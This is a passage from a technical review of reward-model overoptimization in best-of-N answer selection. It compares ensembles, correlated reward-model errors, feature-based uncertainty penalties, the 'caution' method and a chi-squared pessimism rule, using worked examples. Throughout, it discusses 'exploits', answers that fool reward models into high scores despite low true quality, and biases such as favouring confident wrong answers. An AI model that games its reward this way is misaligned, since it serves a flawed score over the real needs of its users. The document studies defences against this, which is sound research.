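Coste and colleagues' results were more hopeful, since their cautious rules prevented overoptimization at every N up to 12,500. However, the same gold reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the selected answers. If it overvalued long answers, smaller models that learned to do the same would not have counted as mistaken. The labelling errors they added were random flips, which did not consistently favour any kind of answer. Ensemble members could still share errors from their common pretraining, but the design excluded errors learned from human annotators' biases.

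Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences but much smaller pools. If the base policy gives a particular kind of answer once in a thousand attempts, a pool of N = 64 has only a 6% chance of containing one. Their best-of-N results therefore provide little evidence about the very rare exploits that matter at N = 12,500.

The two results are compatible, but neither study tested thousands of samples with reward models trained on human preferences, and neither had people judge the selected answers. Coste and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining, so it is unknown whether a pretrain ensemble would do better than a fine-tune ensemble at very large N.

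### What more reward models can remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain mathematically why adding models helps with some errors but not others. They treat each reward model r̂ᵢ as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure might produce. Let r̄ be the average score across all those possible models. The error of any one model then has two parts:

r̂ᵢ − r* = (r̂ᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*).

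Each reward model's error has a part that differs between models, which averaging gradually removes, and a bias that all the models share. The 1/√k convergence to the ideal result requires this shared bias to be zero. Otherwise, the true reward converges at the same rate to what optimizing r̄ would achieve, so adding models brings the policy closer to one that fully reflects the bias.

With a drift penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the policy in the theorem multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose, in the running example, r̄ is 0.95 for exploits and correct for the other answers. Even with an unlimited number of reward models, a policy with β = 0.1 would return exploits 12% of the time and have a true reward of 0.675, compared with 0.768 if it used the true scores. With β = 0.02, it would return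 exploits 98% of the time and have a true reward of 0.013 instead of 0.8.

The paper has no ensemble experiments, and the theorem doesn't cover best-of-N, but a similar argument applies. With enough models, each candidate's mean score approaches r̄, so selecting by the mean returns the candidate with the highest r̄. The minimum instead approaches the lowest score that the training procedure could plausibly give, so it can reject an exploit if at least a few training runs score it low. The drawback is that it also uses the lowest scores for good answers.

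Real ensembles probably have a mixture of shared and separate errors. In an earlier calculation, each added model had an independent 50% chance of overrating any given exploit. Suppose now that one exploit in ten deceives every possible model, and the other nine follow the 50% rule. Selecting by the minimum then gives these expected true rewards:

| Reward models | Exploits that all of them overrate, as a share of all answers | N = 50 | N = 500 |
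|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.484 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.325% | 0.680 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.156% | 0.740 | 0.366 |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 0.761 | 0.485 |

If the errors were fully independent, an ensemble of unlimited size would reach 0.8 in both columns. Because they aren't, the ensemble only delays the loss of true reward until N is ten times larger. Its expected true reward at N = 5,000 is 0.005, the same as for one model at N = 500.

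Smaller, everyday errors have a similar limit. Afrin and Shihab consider k models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has the same variance as the mean of

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

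Correlated errors sharply reduce the benefit of an ensemble in best-of-N. With independent errors, four models at N = 10,000 have the same bound on lost quality as one model at N = 10. With a correlation of 0.5, four models reach that bound at N = 40, and an unlimited number reach it at N = 100. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the corresponding ceiling on accuracy. If each model is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, its formula caps the ensemble's accuracy at 92%.

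In their tests, Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against the scores of another reward model. Any mistake in those reference scores makes all four models appear wrong in the same direction, as a shared error would.

They also prove that no formula using only the models' scores can detect a shared error. Scores of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9 might belong to an excellent answer with a true reward of 0.95 or to an exploit with a true reward of 0, and the models disagree by the same amount in both cases.

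### Does mixing model families help?

If reward models share errors because they share an origin, an obvious remedy is to combine reward models built on different language models. There is good evidence that the starting model matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared two that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, one built on each. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". More broadly, Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. This difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical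 data.

An ensemble built entirely on Llama would therefore probably share Llama's biases, and adding Gemma-based models might offset them. But the reward models in these tests ranked single words, so the results don't show how much a mixed ensemble would improve the selection of full answers.

Averaging reward models can cancel a bias only if it runs in different directions in different models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of which came from the same developer's training process. They found one bias that differed in direction between models and one that did not. The bias that differed was about length, which they tested by comparing wrong answers to math problems with short and long versions of correct answers. An older model favoured the long versions, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they sometimes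 preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Averaging these models might cancel some of the length bias.

To test the effect of confidence, the researchers put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these five would probably keep this bias under any of the usual rules for combining scores, so best-of-N could favour confident mistakes.

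Larger tests of language models as judges also suggest that different families make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

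The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Kohli also tested the judges on preferences between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes on that test. All these tests used fixed items, whereas best-of-N searches for answers with high scores, so it may encounter shared errors more often.

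Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly known link. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend across 130 models, even among models from different developers. Better reward models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

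Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested directly whether mixing families prevents shared mistakes. They used 15 language models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether claims were true. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

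p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 13.0% of false claims will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each judge's error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. A moderate gain in accuracy can therefore help more than a moderate gain in diversity.

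Mixing model families helped even less when the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Even a simple ensemble can expose some serious errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, with the quality of the answers, as scored by a larger reward model. For ordinary answers, there was almost no correlation (−0.05). For extreme answers that the two models scored very differently, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement was a strong sign of poor quality.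 But the researchers had deliberately looked for answers that caused disagreement, so this result doesn't show how many bad answers both models would overrate.

### Checking against something other than scores

Scores can't reveal a fully shared error, so finding one requires other information. Gorbett and colleagues use logic, asking two judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both judges accept both claims, they must share a mistake, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But the check misses the mistake if both judges accept only the false claim, because their verdicts are consistent.

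Developers can also correct a bias they know about. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it from the activations before the model computed its score. This substantially reduced the bias against hedged answers without a significant loss of general accuracy. The same approach worked less well for more complicated biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

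The most direct check on a shared mistake is to use known answers. The four judges in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* came from different model families, yet extended training taught the policy faulty reasoning that most of them accepted. In separate runs, the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts, which prevented most of the drop in accuracy late in training.

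Proving that the remaining shared error is small takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab used math problems with known answers to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage from best-of-N. With 80 pairs of sampled answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimated that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

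## Can doubt about a score be measured with only one reward model?

Scores alone can't reveal an error that every reward model shares. But a reward model also computes features, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, which its last layer combines into the score. These features can indicate whether an answer resembles the ones the reward model was trained on. A selection rule that uses them needs only one reward model, so it avoids most of the computation an ensemble requires.

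An ensemble's estimate of uncertainty is also rough. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate that a variance computed from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. They argue that a reward model should output a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. If that distribution is Gaussian, they recommend scoring the answer by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This penalty is useful only if the variance is calibrated, meaning it is larger where the reward model's errors are larger.

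### Estimates from weights and features

Many settings of a reward model's weights would fit the preference data almost equally well. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimate uncertainty from the range of these settings. They use the Laplace approximation, which describes the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained ones. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. To keep the calculation manageable, they apply the approximation only to LoRA weights, a small set added to the model and trained while the rest stays fixed.

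Let g(x, y) be the rate at which the score changes with each of these weights, and let Σ be the covariance of the Gaussian. The variance of the score is then approximately

Λ(x, y) = g(x, y)ᵀ Σ g(x, y).

A score is uncertain if it depends heavily on weights that the data did not determine precisely. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of either Λ or its square root from the score.

Yang and colleagues tested this with best-of-N in much the same setting as Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter reward model and the same range of N. The gold score of the answers selected by the ordinary reward model eventually fell as N grew, and the Laplace penalty considerably reduced this decline. Both forms of the penalty worked about equally well. An ensemble also did much better than the ordinary reward model, and an ensemble whose members each had a Laplace penalty did best. The paper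 gives these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how close one reward model with a penalty comes to an ensemble.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only the features that enter the last layer. If e(x, y) is the list of features for an answer, they add up the products e·eᵀ over all the answers in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, to get a matrix M. The uncertainty is

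U(x, y) = b·√( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) ),

where b depends on the dataset and the desired level of confidence. Suppose there were only two features, and M had 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the second feature rarely appeared in the data. An answer with features (1, 0) would have an uncertainty of 0.032b, and one with features (0, 1) would have ten times as much. A program needs to compute M⁻¹ only once, so each new answer adds little work.

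Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the network is infinitely wide, U plus a constant bounds the reward model's error with high probability. The constant doesn't affect which answer has the highest penalized score, but it weakens the guarantee for that answer. In their experiments, U rose as the reward model's scores moved away from those of a larger gold model. Three smaller reward models with about the same total size tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries. These experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well U would work for selecting answers.

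Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) apply the same idea to selection in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They fit a linear reward model to fixed features and estimate each annotator's reliability. Their rule returns the answer with the highest lower confidence limit, and they report that it can improve on best-of-N with real language model data. They prove that its expected loss relative to an ideal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the chosen features, so the confidence limits can be narrow but wrong if the features leave out something that matters.

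It is unclear which of these estimates is best. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights performed best in most settings, but a small ensemble of scoring layers beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The tests measured how well each method's uncertainty matched its mistakes on fixed pairs of answers, and did not include best-of-N.

Another option is to compare a new answer with the policy's usual answers instead of with the preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this by measuring how far an answer's features lie from those of answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Answers that exploited the reward model were consistently much further away than normal ones. Yu and colleagues' method, caution, makes a similar comparison for best-of-N, but uses a neural network to learn what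 ordinary answers look like.

### How caution works

Pessimistic selection can reverse a technique that helps programs explore. Random network distillation, introduced in 2018, gives a program a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't seen before, and it uses two neural networks to recognize them. The first, the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output in situations the program has already visited. The predictor's error is usually small in familiar situations and larger in new ones, so the program receives a bonus where the error is large.

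Yu and colleagues turn this bonus into a penalty, because an unfamiliar answer is one whose score may be wrong. They also replace the random target with part of the reward model. The target T(x, y) is the reward model's hidden state, its list of intermediate features, after the first ten layers. The predictor P(x, y) is a separate network with a simpler design. It learns from answers that the base policy gives to training prompts, by minimizing the squared error

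α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Training needs prompts, but no preference labels or correct answers. In the experiments, it used at most 5,000 examples, made five passes through them and required a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The predictor then stays fixed, whereas an exploring program has to keep updating its predictor.

Scores and prediction errors have different scales, so Yu and colleagues normalize both. They subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, both calculated from a separate set of answers. Only the division affects which candidate wins, because it determines how much error cancels a given advantage in score.

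The paper defines the penalized score as r̂ − λα. However, its experiments label a weight of 0 as the reward model alone and a weight of 1 as the penalty alone, which implies a weighted average:

(1 − w)·r̂(x, y) − w·α(x, y).

A weight of w = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4 in the original formula. The appendix gives the default weight as 0.2 in its text and 0.8 in its list of settings. The main results are much closer to those the paper reports for 0.8, so the team probably used 0.8.

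A heavy weight has a drawback. Suppose an exploit, a good answer and a mediocre answer have the normalized scores and errors below, and the mediocre answer is more typical than average.

| Answer | Score | Prediction error | Result, w = 0 | Result, w = 0.2 | Result, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Good | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mediocre but typical | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

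With no penalty, the exploit is selected. A penalty weight of 0.2 is enough to select the good answer, but a weight of 0.8 selects the mediocre one because it is the most typical. The heavier weight is a good choice only if typical answers tend to be correct or the reward model's score is not very informative.

Caution adds little computation. Yu and colleagues count two extra passes through a network for each answer, one for the target and one for the predictor. The reward model already computes the target features when it scores an answer, so a program that saves them needs only the predictor's pass. The total computation is then roughly that of scoring each answer twice, compared with five times for an ensemble of five reward models.

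### Accuracy with up to 512 samples

Yu and colleagues tested caution and best-of-N with the same base policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the same reward model, OASST, which had outperformed two small Skywork reward models in a preliminary comparison. They trained the predictor only on answers to training prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder math problems in MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which includes reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N for each rule and at N = 512.

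| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (best-of-N) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule's peak accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than best-of-N's, and its accuracy at N = 512 was 9.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues report the gains as 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative increases, and the second compares the combined rule's peak with best-of-N's accuracy at N = 512.

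They also write that accuracy on GSM8K improved monotonically with N, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The drop may be partly noise, since the peak is the highest of ten measurements. Other tables in the paper also give slightly different results for what appears to be the same configuration, including one with no drop. The safest reading is that accuracy stayed roughly level at large N.

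The benefit was less consistent on the other tasks. The combined rule's peak on MATH-500 was only 0.8 points higher than best-of-N's, which is within the margin of error. On BigBench-Hard, it avoided best-of-N's near-total collapse but still lost about two-fifths of its peak accuracy, so anyone using it on such problems would still need to limit N.

### A penalty that works without the score

Surprisingly, the penalty did better on both harder sets when used without the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, adding the score halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%.

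Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is unreliable on problems much harder than its training problems, so it selects answers that merely look good. This explains why the score does harm, but not why the penalty alone beats best-of-N's peak on all three sets. A pure measure of doubt contains no information about which trustworthy answer is best. In the running example, using only a penalty that identified every exploit and treated all other answers alike would give an expected true reward of 0.588, below best-of-N's peak of 0.721. Caution's penalty must therefore contain information about quality as well as doubt. On these tasks, answers that the predictor finds familiar seem to be correct more often.

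This makes caution harder to interpret as pessimism. In the usual guarantee, the penalty covers the reward model's error, and the score identifies the best of the remaining candidates. Here the penalty acts partly as a second reward model that gives typical answers higher scores. It could work well on tasks where typical answers are good but badly where the best answers look unusual. Yu and colleagues criticize the chi-squared rule for suppressing unusual good answers, but a penalty based on prediction error can also suppress an answer that is unusual because it is better.

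The right weight also depends on the task. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results on GSM8K, but a weight of 1 did better than the combined setting on the harder sets. To find out that a reward model is unreliable on a new task, a developer would usually need some answers whose correctness is already known.

### Why the target matters

Yu and colleagues also trained predictors on a random target, as in ordinary random network distillation, to test whether the reward model's features were necessary. They compared the two kinds of target on GSM8K at several weights.

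| Weight of the penalty | Peak, reward model features | Peak, random target | N = 512, reward model features | N = 512, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score alone) | 78.9 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 81.3 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

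With reward model features, a weight of 0.8 improved accuracy at N = 512 by 9.8 points. With a random target, the same weight improved it by 3.7 points and slightly lowered peak accuracy. The random target therefore gave some protection against overoptimization, although the paper describes it as offering little benefit. It never raised best-of-N's peak accuracy.

The likely reason is that answers can be unusual in many ways unrelated to quality. A random target might respond as strongly to an unusual name in a math problem as to a missing step. The reward model's features are more likely to reflect differences that affect the score, because they come from a network trained to score answers. But they may also miss problems that the reward model never learned to detect. If an exploit and a good answer produce the same features after ten layers, they will get the same score, and no penalty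 based on those features can separate them reliably.

A smaller experiment supports using more of the reward model's layers. With 100 GSM8K problems and 100 answers to each, accuracy at the largest N was 77% with two layers, 78% with six and 84% with ten. Each problem accounts for one percentage point, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend was consistent.

### A better predictor can select worse answers

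Yu and colleagues found that the predictor with the lowest error on ordinary answers can be the wrong choice. They compared simplified predictors with full ones that had the same internal design as the reward model. They also varied whether the predictor shared the reward model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words or parts of words) or learned its own from scratch.

| Predictor | Prediction loss | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at largest N |
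|---|---|---|---|
| Full, shared and trainable embeddings | 0.127 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Full, shared and frozen embeddings | 0.127 | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Simplified, shared and trainable embeddings | 0.242 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Simplified, shared and frozen embeddings | 0.246 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Simplified, separate embeddings | 0.255 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| Simplified, without a final projection layer | 0.281 | 81.8 | 81.3 |

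The full predictors had about half the loss of the simplified ones, but their selections were less accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor with the same design as its target can reproduce the features even for unusual answers. Its error is then small everywhere, so it no longer indicates which answers are unusual. A predictor that is too weak would presumably also fail, because its errors would be large even on ordinary answers.

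The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from the contrast between the two designs. Among the four simplified predictors, higher loss did not consistently mean better or worse selection. The result still creates a practical problem, because loss on ordinary answers is the easiest thing to measure. The more relevant measure is the difference in error between trustworthy answers and exploits, which requires examples of exploits. Coste and colleagues similarly found that the usual validation loss did not identify which reward models would resist overoptimization.

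### Doubt or familiar formatting?

The penalty might improve accuracy by identifying answers whose scores are unreliable, but it might also do so by favouring answers in the required format. The GSM8K prompt required answers to end with four hash signs followed by the final number. Yu and colleagues' case study shows that the reward model often failed to account for this instruction, while the penalty strongly favoured answers that followed it.

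In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks how much more Raymond does than David, which is 100 pounds. Among 1,000 candidates, the reward model gave its highest score to a long solution that used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, reached 50 pounds, and lacked the required last line. With the penalty, this solution fell to 996th place.

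For another question, about the number of rodents in a pet shop, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000. The penalty moved this answer, which ended with the required line, to first place. Both changes improved the selection, but the format alone could have caused either one.

Two more pairs of answers in the appendix leave the same ambiguity. In one pair, the answer with the higher reward score treats a monthly interest rate as an annual one. In the other, the higher-scoring answer counts 50 birds on each of two days, when 50 was the total for both. Both wrong answers lack the required last line, and both correct answers include it. So in every example the paper prints, the correct answers are also the correctly formatted ones. A clearer test would include wrong answers that are correctly formatted and correct answers that aren't.

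Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this effect. They explain that on easier problems most answers contain the correct number but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out the badly formatted ones. This suggests the grading program could mark a correct solution wrong because its last line was missing. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from selecting answers the program can read rather than from better reasoning.

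The length limit could add to the effect. The team cut answers off at 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other sets, choosing the higher limit so that fewer answers would end before reaching a conclusion. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, a larger pool makes it more likely that the selected answer was cut off before giving its result. This could account for some of best-of-N's collapse on BigBench-Hard, but the paper doesn't report how many selected answers were incomplete.

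Following instructions is part of answering well, so a penalty that improves formatting is still useful. But a developer could get that benefit more easily by discarding every answer without the required line and applying best-of-N to the rest. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so its experiments show that the penalty protects against one common weakness of this reward model but leave uncertain whether it can detect errors in well-formatted answers.

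### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified mathematical model. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The true reward is a linear function that depends only on a few directions, which span a subspace V. The reward model is also linear and weights the directions in V correctly, but it adds a spurious term that depends on the remaining directions. They treat the two groups of directions as independent.

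The predictor learns to match a random target using only answers that lie within V. Training makes it agree with the target in those directions but doesn't change how it responds to other directions. Its error on a new answer therefore grows with how far the answer extends outside V, which is where the reward model can be wrong. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear networks and, less precisely, for simple networks with one hidden layer.

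Under these assumptions, caution's advantage over best-of-N in expected true reward eventually grows at least in proportion to √log N. Its loss relative to the best candidate in the pool also becomes negligible as a share of that candidate's reward. Best-of-N never catches up. If ρ is the standard deviation of the spurious term divided by that of the true reward, then

expected true reward of best-of-N = (expected true reward of the best candidate) / √(1 + ρ²).

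With ρ = 1, best-of-N achieves about 71% of the best candidate's reward at every N. Its true reward therefore keeps rising as N grows, just as Gui and colleagues found for independent Gaussian noise. The theorem shows that cautious selection can make better use of extra samples, but it doesn't cover the problem caution is meant to prevent, where true reward falls as N grows.

The guarantee can also require a very large N before it exceeds the expected true reward of best-of-N. It says that caution's expected true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most a constant that does not depend on N. Suppose ρ = 1, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the spurious term involves a single direction and the penalty measures that direction perfectly. The constant is then about 0.80. At N = 10, best-of-N has an expected true reward of 1.09, while caution is guaranteed only 0.74. At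 N = 512, best-of-N has 2.15 and caution is guaranteed 2.25. With 100 equally variable directions outside V, the guarantee would not exceed best-of-N until N passed 10¹⁵⁰. Caution might do better than its guarantee, but the theorem alone gives little reason to expect an advantage at practical sample sizes.

The theorem's random target is another mismatch with the experiments, where it worked much less well than the reward model's features. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the predictor is trained only on answers in V. In practice, it is trained on the base policy's answers, which in the theorem's setting extend in every direction. A linear predictor trained on them would match the target everywhere, so its error would be zero for every answer and caution would become ordinary best-of-N.

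A real predictor has limited capacity and training data, so it can remain inaccurate on rare answers. How rare an answer must be for this to happen is an open question. In the running example, exploits make up 1% of the base policy's answers, so a training set of 5,000 answers would contain about 50 exploits. If the predictor learned to reproduce their features, the penalty would treat exploits as ordinary answers.

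## How does the chi-squared rule limit the choice of answers the base policy rarely gives?

Caution works only if its predictor fails to learn the features of exploits. The chi-squared rule doesn't have this limitation because it penalizes large density ratios rather than detecting exploits. Huang and colleagues presented the rule at ICML 2025 as the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm.

### A penalty on concentrating the choice

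Best-of-N always returns the top answer in its pool, whereas InferenceTimePessimism makes a weighted random choice. For a given prompt, it aims at the distribution of answers π that maximizes

E over y from π of [ r̂(y) ] − β·D(π),

where D(π) is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy and β is a positive number that sets how heavily the divergence counts. The divergence measures how far the density ratio is from 1:

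D(π) = ½ · E over y from π_ref of [ (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ].

Expanding the square gives a simpler form. Under the base policy, the density ratio averages 1 and its square averages C(π), the coverage coefficient of π itself. Therefore

D(π) = (C(π) − 1)/2.

In the running example, 70% of answers are ordinary and score 0.5, 29% are good and score 0.8, and 1% are exploits and score 1. Different ways of answering compare as follows when β = 0.05.

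| Way of answering | Expected score | C(π) | Penalty | Score minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.592 | 1 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.582 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.789 | 2.96 | 0.049 | 0.740 | 0.721 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.879 | 16.9 | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| Exploits only | 1 | 100 | 2.475 | −1.475 | 0 |
| Chi-squared rule | 0.814 | 3.49 | 0.062 | 0.752 | 0.742 |

Returning only exploits would give the highest score, but the penalty is more than twice as large as that score.

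### Which answers the rule returns

Moving a little probability to answer y changes the objective at a rate of r̂(y) − β·π(y)/π_ref(y). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer that π returns, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Let λ be the shared rate. (In earlier sections, λ was the weight of a penalty. Here it is a threshold on the score.) Solving for the density ratio gives (r̂(y) − λ)/β. An answer with a score of λ or less would have a ratio of zero or below, so it gets no probability. The solution is

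π(y) = π_ref(y) · relu((r̂(y) − λ)/β), where relu(z) = max(z, 0).

Huang and colleagues prove that this is the only optimum. The threshold λ, which they call the normalization constant, is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The density ratio depends only on the score, so two answers with the same score get the same ratio even if one is a million times less likely under the base policy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, nevertheless describe the rule as penalizing candidates that are unlikely under the base policy. The distinction matters because almost any long answer, good or bad, has a tiny probability of appearing word for word. The rule instead limits the total share of a rare kind of answer. If exploits make up 1% of the base policy's output and their density ratio is 7.2, they make up 7.2% of what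 the rule returns.

The same limit applies to rare good answers. If one answer in a million is brilliant, a density ratio of 7.2 raises its share only to 7.2 in a million, no matter how many samples the program draws. In this sense, Yu and colleagues are right to object to distribution-level pessimism.

### Finding the threshold from a pool of scores

Computing λ exactly would require the scores and probabilities of all possible answers. The program estimates it from N sampled answers instead, by solving

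(1/N) · Σᵢ relu((r̂(yᵢ) − λ)/β) = 1.

The left side falls steadily as λ rises until it reaches zero, so there is one solution, and the program can find it by working through the sorted scores:

1. Assume that every score is above the threshold. The equation then gives λ = (average score) − β.
2. If this λ is below the lowest score, the assumption was right and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, drop the answers with the lowest score and solve again. If S is the sum of the remaining scores and m is how many remain, the new value is λ = (S/N − β)/(m/N).
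4. Repeat until λ is below the lowest remaining score.

Suppose a pool of 100 contains 70 ordinary answers, 29 good ones and one exploit, and β = 0.05. The average score is 0.592, so the first attempt gives λ = 0.542. This is above the ordinary answers' score of 0.5, so the program drops them. The remaining scores add up to 24.2, and the second attempt gives λ = (0.242 − 0.05)/0.3 = 0.64. This is below the good answers' score of 0.8, so the search ends. The density ratio is (0.8 − 0.64)/0.05 = 3.2 for each good answer and (1 − 0.64)/0.05 = 7.2 for the exploit. The good answers together get 92.8% of the probability and the exploit gets 7.2%, so the expected true reward is 0.928 × 0.8 = 0.742.

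A single exploit has little effect on the threshold. If the pool contained 30 good answers and no exploit, λ would be 0.633 instead of 0.64. Under best-of-N, removing the exploit would change which answer the program returns.

Adding a constant to every score raises the threshold λ by the same amount and leaves the density ratios unchanged, so the rule is unaffected by the arbitrary offsets that can make an ensemble fail.

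### Drawing the answer

The program can't sample directly from π, so it uses rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. Let R_max be the highest possible score. The largest possible density ratio is then

M = (R_max − λ)/β.

The program draws an answer from the base policy and accepts it with probability relu((r̂(y) − λ)/β)/M. It repeats this until it accepts an answer, then returns that answer. The probability of accepting an answer is proportional to its density ratio, so the accepted answers follow π.

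In the example, R_max = 1 and M = 7.2. The program rejects every ordinary answer, accepts a good one 3.2/7.2 = 44% of the time and always accepts an exploit. It takes M draws on average to accept an answer, which is 7.2 here. With N = 50, the chance that it accepts nothing is 0.06%. Increasing N to 500 leaves its expected true reward at 0.742, while best-of-N's falls to 0.005.

With N = 7, the algorithm has a 35% chance of accepting nothing, in which case it returns one extra answer from the base policy without checking its score. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues instead returned the highest-scoring answer in the pool, as ordinary best-of-N does. They argue that this is reasonable because it happens mostly when N is small, where best-of-N still works well. They also drew the result from the same N answers they used to estimate λ, although the algorithm as written draws a new set.

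M affects how much sampling the rule requires. If a developer set R_max at 2 when no score exceeded 1, M would be 27.2. The program would return the same distribution of answers but need nearly four times as many draws.

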